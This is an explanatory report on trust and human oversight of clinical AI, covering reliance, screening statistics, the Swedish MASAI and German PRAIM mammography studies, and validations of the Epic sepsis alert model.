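# Trust in clinical AI: assurance, human oversight and the role of skilled clinicians

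## Trust, assurance and human oversight: the terms and the measures

Clinical AI is software that takes in patient data, such as a mammogram, a series of blood results or a typed list of symptoms, and produces output that a clinician or patient can act on. Predictive tools estimate the chance that a person has a disease or will soon deteriorate. Generative tools draft notes, suggest diagnoses and reply to patients. Most of them use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and able to answer questions and write in ordinary language. Radiology accounted for 78% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025 (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Whether a hospital should act on a tool's output, and who should look at it first,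 depends on a few ideas about trust and a few ways of counting errors.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. People often trust what is untrustworthy or distrust what is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each in *What makes a Good Auditor?* Investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the disease. O'Neill also cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth. Such a poll easily measures trust, but it is no evidence that doctors deserve it. On her account, trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, so a campaign to raise clinicians' trust in AI benefits them only if the AI deserves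 that trust.

Researchers who study automation add that trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026). If a nurse believes an accurate alarm because the sales brochure was glossy, the nurse is right only by luck. Justified trust in a clinical tool is therefore reliance that matches the tool's demonstrated performance on the task and in the setting where it is used. Good results on chest X-rays from adults in a university hospital do not justify relying on the same software for children in a rural clinic.

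Reliance is the behaviour of people acting on advice or rejecting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both can hurt patients. A radiologist who over-relies may dismiss a visible tumour because the software cleared the scan. A ward team that under-relies may dismiss a correct warning and miss the hours when treatment would have worked best. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians make both mistakes. It also found studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw the tool err, even though it was still performing within the expected range. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly under-relied. They kept their own correct answer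 against wrong advice 86% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 10% of the time.

A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers but draws on the same research tradition, recommends measuring how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. However, of the 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, so their results may not carry over to a consultant with twenty years of practice.

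Some writers would not apply the word "trust" to software at all, because an algorithm makes no commitments and so cannot break any. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) take a milder view in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They argue that trust belongs to the developers, regulators and hospitals behind a tool, who can answer for their choices. In their view, a clinician should rely on a tool's output rather than trust it, and only as far as there are grounds to do so for that patient. They also point out that one radiologist's misses depend largely on that radiologist's blind spots and tiredness, whereas a model's misses tend to fall on the same group of patients in every hospital that runs it.

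A busy clinician cannot investigate all this alone and needs assurance, meaning the evidence, checks and monitoring that allow someone other than the developer to establish that a tool is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and hospitals do much of this work, sometimes through a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. O'Neill's remarks on auditing apply directly to assurance. An audit gives indirect evidence of trustworthiness to people who cannot check for themselves, but it fails them if it rewards box-ticking or produces results too obscure for them to use.

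### Who can stop an error, and when

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI gives a second opinion. The clinician examines the patient or reads the image, looks at the tool's output, and then decides. This is called having a human in the loop, because a clinician must review or approve the output before it takes effect and can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Hanhart and Zohar want trainees to record their own reading before they see the tool's, because a clinician who hasn't formed an estimate has nothing to compare the output with.

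A tool that sorts cases affects who reviews each case and when. It may put urgent scans at the top of a list, or send some cases to a specialist and others to nobody. Clinicians can still stop its false alarms because those cases reach them, but they may see a wrongly cleared case late or never. If cleared cases skip review, the software has a human in the loop only for the patients it flags. Participants at a 2024 workshop, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2024), considered software that measures a blood vessel for later human review less risky than software that lets mammograms bypass human review.

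With a human on the loop, the AI acts first and a clinician supervises, audits or steps in afterwards. The AI might start an outreach call or assign a patient to a triage category, and staff later check a sample of cases plus any that the system refers to them. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, say the question is whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. That depends heavily on the action, since staff can cancel a wrongly booked appointment but cannot take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed.

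Finally, the AI may act alone, with no routine review of individual cases even afterwards. The remaining safeguards are the rules by which the software refers difficult cases to a person, the chance that the patient notices something wrong, and monitoring of aggregate results, which usually helps later patients rather than the one affected. An autonomous system is any tool whose output takes effect on a patient's care without a clinician reviewing that case first, so the term also covers tools that are audited afterwards.

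The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to describe their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, classifies AI software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Assistive software presents relevant data, augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and autonomous software draws its own conclusions. The label "autonomous" can mislead, because at Level I, the first of its three levels, a clinician must still accept or reject each recommendation, which keeps a human in the loop. Level II allows a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

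Including a review step in a workflow does not guarantee that a reviewer will properly check the output. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on legal liability, distinguishes formal oversight, where the workflow merely contains a step for a human, from meaningful oversight, where the reviewer has the time, information and competence to judge the output and does not accept it as a matter of routine. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined". AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* would involve people in designing the tool, using it at the bedside, deciding whether to deploy it, and monitoring and updating it later. AMIA reasons that a clinician in a short consultation has too little information to carry the whole burden of oversight.

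Some participants in the Stanford workshop warned that requiring a human in the loop every time would add to doctors' workload and might make them feel less accountable for the decision. They offered the medical laboratory as a model, where machines process samples under a physician's general oversight, staff run regular quality checks, and a person looks at any value outside the expected range. Most respondents to the workshop's poll thought AI could do without a human in the loop given other safeguards, though this was an invited group of 55 and not a representative sample of the profession.

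### Counting errors

Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The tool correctly flags 90% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the people without it (its specificity).

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Tool clears | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

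Most of the people flagged are healthy, even though both percentages sound excellent. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%. It is this low because there are so many healthy people that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the sick.

Predictive value therefore depends on how common the disease is. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same tool flags 900 of them and 450 patients without it, so its positive predictive value is 67%. This is one reason why a figure from one setting may be a poor guide to performance in another.

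Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the screening example, the tool classifies about 95% of people correctly, but a tool that cleared everybody would be correct for about 99% and would find no disease. Developers often quote the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a tool's scores separate people with the disease from people without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not show how the tool performs at the cut-off a hospital picks. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so somebody has to choose the balance. False alarms waste work, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* notes that frequent alerts with low specificity can also tire clinicians and lower their trust. Clinicians who have dealt with many of the 495 false alarms may then ignore one of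 the 90 correct alerts.

### From stored data to patients

Developers normally begin testing a model on stored data, such as old scans or records with the correct answers already recorded. The test cases must be independent of the training cases. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), tells developers to look for hidden links between the two sets through shared patients, sites or data collection methods. External validation goes further by testing the model on patients and sites that were not used to develop it. IMDRF calls for more external validation where the risk is higher.

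A hospital can also run the tool silently before using it in care. The tool processes live patient data, and staff log its output but hide it from the people giving care. Silent running shows whether the tool is accurate locally and how many alerts a ward should expect. Poursoltan and colleagues stress that it cannot show whether patients would do better, because nobody giving care has yet acted on the output.

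The next step is to test how clinicians perform when they use the tool. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* argues that the relevant comparison is usually between clinicians who use AI and those who do not, rather than between AI and doctors. IMDRF likewise asks for "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation".

An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose clinicians review only the 585 people whom the tool flagged above. They correctly reject 400 of the 495 false alarms, but they also reject 15 of the 90 true ones. The team's sensitivity is now 75%, well below the tool's 90%, while its positive predictive value has risen from 15% to 44%. The team also misses the 10 people whom the tool wrongly cleared, because nobody reviewed them. The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that clinicians reject, is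 71%, but that figure alone would not show how well the clinicians were doing. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is really checking its recommendations.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to rejecting it. Experimenters test for it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Problems with how people use these tools also appear after release. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Twelve of the recalled devices had reports of usage problems, such as people not using the software as its maker expected, and 11 had reports of software faults.

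A randomised trial assigns patients, or sometimes whole clinics, by chance to care with or without the tool, so that any difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tool. The most informative trials measure outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new way of working is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and it succeeds if the result, allowing for statistical uncertainty, rules out a loss that large. Investigators use this design when the new way has another advantage, such as saving staff time. Success does not show that the new way is better, or even exactly as good.

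Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices they examined to a registered trial, and only 3 to a trial of patient-centred outcomes. They found the registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some, but they would have to have missed a great many for trials to be common. The effect of missing studies on safety is less clear. In the data that Ren and colleagues collected, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped so much that there may be no difference.

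Monitoring after release is meant to detect drift, a change in a tool's performance because patients, equipment, practice or the software have changed. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a tool's performance can seem to decline because the tool is working. Suppose the 100 cases in the example are patients who will collapse within a day unless treated, and staff respond to the alerts and save 45 of the 90 whom the tool correctly flagged. Those 45 now look like false alarms in the records, and the positive predictive value appears to fall from 15% to 8%.

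Clinicians also change. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after relying on a tool. Hanhart and Zohar add "never-skilling", where a trainee who has always had the tool never acquires that ability. Either would weaken the human check that most of these arrangements depend on, and a hospital that monitored only the software would not detect it.

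## Breast screening in Sweden, where AI decides how many radiologists read

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). The second reader catches some cancers that the first would miss. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that puts the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women screened, or roughly one for every 2,300. Nearly all the women are healthy, so the second radiologist mostly confirms that nothing is wrong, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång's team at Lund University ran MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of an alternative, in which AI software decides which mammograms get a second reader.

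### Why the trial counted interval cancers

Within weeks, a screening programme can count the cancers it has found, but those it missed come to light only later, when a woman notices a lump or a doctor finds the disease before her next appointment. Interval cancers are breast cancers that doctors diagnose after a mammogram was judged clear, either between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Some were invisible at the time, but in about 20–30% of cases, reviewers who re-examined the earlier mammogram saw highly suspicious signs.

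The number of cancers found at screening is a weaker measure, because some of them might never have harmed the woman. Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image of the breast. It finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. The investigators made the interval cancer rate their main outcome because, if removing the second reader caused screening to miss dangerous tumours, those tumours would tend to appear as interval cancers.

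### How the software sorted the mammograms

A radiographer took the images as usual, and the hospital's image archive then randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, which is normal practice in that part of Sweden.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score before they started reading. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. The program also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women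 for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either group, a radiologist could take a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

Hanhart and Zohar would have trainees read the images before seeing the AI's output, but the MASAI investigators deliberately showed radiologists the score. They expected a radiologist who saw a low score to recall fewer healthy women, and one who saw a score of 10 to look more carefully. The danger is that a low score could also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer.

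Some evidence suggests that radiologists still used their own judgement when the software gave a high risk score. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. If they had recalled all 490 and found no further cancers, false alarms in the whole AI group would have risen by almost half. It is harder to tell how low scores affected their judgement. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, and they might have found more if they had not seen the scores. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is now running the same software on the control group's mammograms, which will allow it to compare how radiologists with and without the scores handled low-risk and high-risk images.

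### More cancers found in fewer readings

The investigators randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The women and the radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. The same radiologists read for both groups, so each rolled a die before every session to decide which group's images to read.

The investigators also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for all the women, and the results on interval cancers followed in 2026.

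| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had slightly more recalls, a difference that could be due to chance, and the false-positive rate was nearly the same in both groups.

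The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, which nobody timed. Lång and colleagues estimated that, for the first 80,000 women in the trial, one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to read the AI group's examinations than the control group's, assuming each examination takes the same time in both groups. But a radiologist who knows that nobody else will read an examination may well read it more slowly.

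### What the "12% reduction" means

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates, 0.88, is the source of the widely reported "12% reduction".

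The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two ways of reading were equally good, about 41 of every 100 such trials would still show a gap at least this large.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success as at most 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported reading. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the trial established non-inferiority. To show superiority, the whole interval would have had to be below zero. With 93 interval cancers in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 68 or fewer, and it had 82.

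The trial passed narrowly. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the two methods would have performed identically, but the upper limit would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have missed its 20% margin. Whether that margin was right is also debatable. At the control group's rate, it amounts to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. A health service very short of radiologists might accept that increase, but a patient might not.

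Some coverage left this out, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), which reported that AI-assisted screening had "achieved a 12% reduction". But the investigators wrote in their paper that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the reduction nonsignificant.

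The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Compared with the control group, there were fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer that had reached at least the second tumour stage, T2 (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The paper presents these counts only as description, and they are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference. They are too weak to support Lång's claim to The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that earlier detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings.

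### The extra cancers

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because the investigators could calculate sensitivity only from cancers that had been found, by screening or otherwise. Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group.

Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same amount of cancer. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of the difference. Some of the 65 probably have undetected counterparts in the control group that the next screening will find. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused illness and the women were treated unnecessarily. An overdiagnosed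 cancer raises measured sensitivity as much as a dangerous one caught in time.

Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and in some cases never will. Radiologists found 68 of these in the AI group and 45 in the control group. In one study, older computer-aided detection software raised the detection of in situ cancer by 34% without finding more invasive cancer, and it also caused more false alarms. MASAI's results look better, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, with no increase in the lowest grade. The European position paper takes the small, node-negative tumours as a sign of real benefit. That may be right, but overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours that have not spread. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should help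 settle the question. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in that round.

### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use the AI

The German PRAIM study was over four times the size of MASAI and included 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the results. Two radiologists still read each mammogram independently, and either could use a viewer with AI support.

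Software from the Berlin company Vara tagged the examinations it rated least suspicious, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% for what the company calls a safety net. The radiologist first read these examinations without an alert. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. This order keeps the radiologist's first judgement of these examinations independent. The "normal" tags, however, were visible from the start, much like the scores in MASAI.

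Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of cancers in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the alerts they rejected were right. In the main analysis, 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups.

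PRAIM was observational, however, and letting radiologists choose when to use AI created a serious bias. Some read the images tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group received more than its share of suspicious images. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give more weight to comparisons in which a similar image was about equally likely to be read with or without AI. Before that adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the headline effect comes from the statistical correction. The correction passed several checks, including a sham comparison in which AI could have had no effect and the corrected analysis found almost no difference. Still, random assignment before each reading session deals with the bias more convincingly. Vara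 is also among the authors' affiliations.

PRAIM supports the finding that radiologists detect more cancer with AI, and it covered a much wider range of equipment than MASAI. It provides no evidence yet on interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to measure. It also adds to the concern about overdiagnosis, because in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers was smaller and could be due to chance.

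### One reader or none

MASAI gives good evidence that one radiologist is enough for most screening mammograms if software selects which ones need two. In the safety analysis, 92% of the examinations in the AI group had a single reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test AI reading alone. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study therefore "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

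Health services might understandably want to go further and leave low-risk examinations to AI alone. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" images in the AI group, reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of stored tomosynthesis scans, which estimated that radiologists could skip about 70% of the reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

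Some researchers think there is already enough evidence for AI to replace radiologists' reads. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, compared different combinations of readers on the same mammograms. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Fredrik Strand, its senior author, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads".

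But these figures come from simulations or from studies in which radiologists also read the images, and they count only cancers found at screening, so they leave out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed. A radiologist also has information that is not in the image. In MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls among women whose mammograms had a single reader were for symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. Software that already grades eye photographs without a clinician had to go through its own trials. Breast screening would likewise need a trial in which no radiologist reads some women's mammograms, with interval cancers as the outcome.

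### Beyond one Swedish reading centre

The MASAI images came from four screening sites, but 16 radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all of them. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A service with less practised staff cannot assume that a single reader will do as well. This matters more as time passes, because radiologists may come to rely too much on software with a good record, as Lång and colleagues warn. In a laboratory study, radiologists became less accurate when researchers gave them wrong AI ratings.

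The MASAI trial used one model of mammography machine and one version of one program, so its cut-offs may not suit another population or machine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography software on live cases at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, the images differed enough from the stored ones that the software needed new thresholds. That study found no systematic differences between demographic groups. The MASAI investigators could not check for differences by ethnicity because they did not collect the data.

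British women also wait longer between screens, three years compared with 18 months or two years in Sweden, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow. Two years of follow-up is far too short to show whether AI-supported screening affects deaths from breast cancer. Fewer interval cancers would be a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but MASAI has not firmly established that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

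Health services have begun using AI in breast screening before all the questions about it have been answered. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to use it, and Lång calls the technical hurdle low. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI and reading work fell by a third, though the comparison was not randomised.

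Britain chose to run a larger trial first. In November 2026, the NHS began inviting women to EDITH, a study described in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. It is to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years and will use four AI systems, so its results should depend less on a single product. One group will have standard double reading. In two AI-assisted groups, one specialist will read the images with a low likelihood of cancer and two will read the others, according to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says the trial "won't be a quick fix" for the shortage of radiologists. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiology workforce is due to retire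 by 2030, soon after EDITH finishes recruiting.

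## Ward monitoring: sepsis and deterioration alerts

Patients on ordinary hospital wards can get much worse between checks. Their pulse, breathing, blood pressure or alertness can be abnormal for several hours before a cardiac arrest, an emergency transfer to intensive care or death (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*). Many ward alerts are designed to detect sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing.

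Nobody on a ward is waiting for the software's output, so an alert has to interrupt a nurse or doctor who is busy with someone else, whereas in breast screening a radiologist was going to look at the image anyway.

### From the record to the bedside

A ward alert starts with data that staff have already entered in the patient's electronic record, such as temperature, blood results, diagnoses and medicines. Software turns these into a risk score, which it recalculates regularly, in some systems every 15 minutes. It sends an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Someone then has to notice the alert, examine the patient, decide whether the alert is right and start treatment, and the patient benefits only once treatment starts. Patients with low scores still get their usual checks, so those the software misses should be no worse off than they would be without it, unless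 staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

An early randomised trial showed that accurate alerts do not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of these tools, describes how Bailey and colleagues (2013) tested real-time alerts among 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The review reports that the alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. But when the software sent them to the nurse manager, flagged patients were just as likely to die or need intensive care as flagged patients in the control group.

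### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals activated. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction tool in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63.

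Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The software raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Michigan's alert threshold was within the range that Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so an unusual threshold does not explain these results.

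An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet acted. The model flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 cases (7%). Clinicians had promptly treated most of the other septic patients it flagged, without its help.

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. Singh said this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he said Epic's analysis was not wrong. A model that predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis does little to help them when they have missed it.

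The model also used antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons for its poor performance. A doctor who suspects a serious infection often orders a blood culture and antibiotics. If those orders raise the score, the alert only reflects the doctor's suspicion.

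The October 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* summarises a later test of this problem. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers used all the data. The figure fell to 63% when they used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If these are AUROC values, as seems likely, 53% is barely better than chance.

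Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations, so the model was worse than chance in one setting and quite good in another. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good warning would be especially valuable in these hospitals.

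### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with organ damage, instead of billing codes. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals in 95 organisations using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

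Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the septic patients in the analysis.

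| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians first acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

At Michigan, these results imply about 25 correct alerts, 160 false alarms and 16 missed cases per 1,000 encounters. Thresholds also differ so much between hospitals that one hospital could not safely copy another's. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of septic patients at Emory but would have caught far fewer at Michigan.

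The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them all as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Version 2 seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But their definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so it left out septic patients whom nobody treated. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

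All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere without tuning. The study was not designed to test whether version 2 reduces deaths.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

Even with the better model, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. The hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces their number but does not make them more accurate. Staff may still develop alert fatigue and stop responding even to correct alerts.

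In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The commentary attributes this to workload as well as the model. At the positive predictive value found in Michigan, 88% of alerts would be false alarms, so nurses could easily get into the habit of ignoring them.

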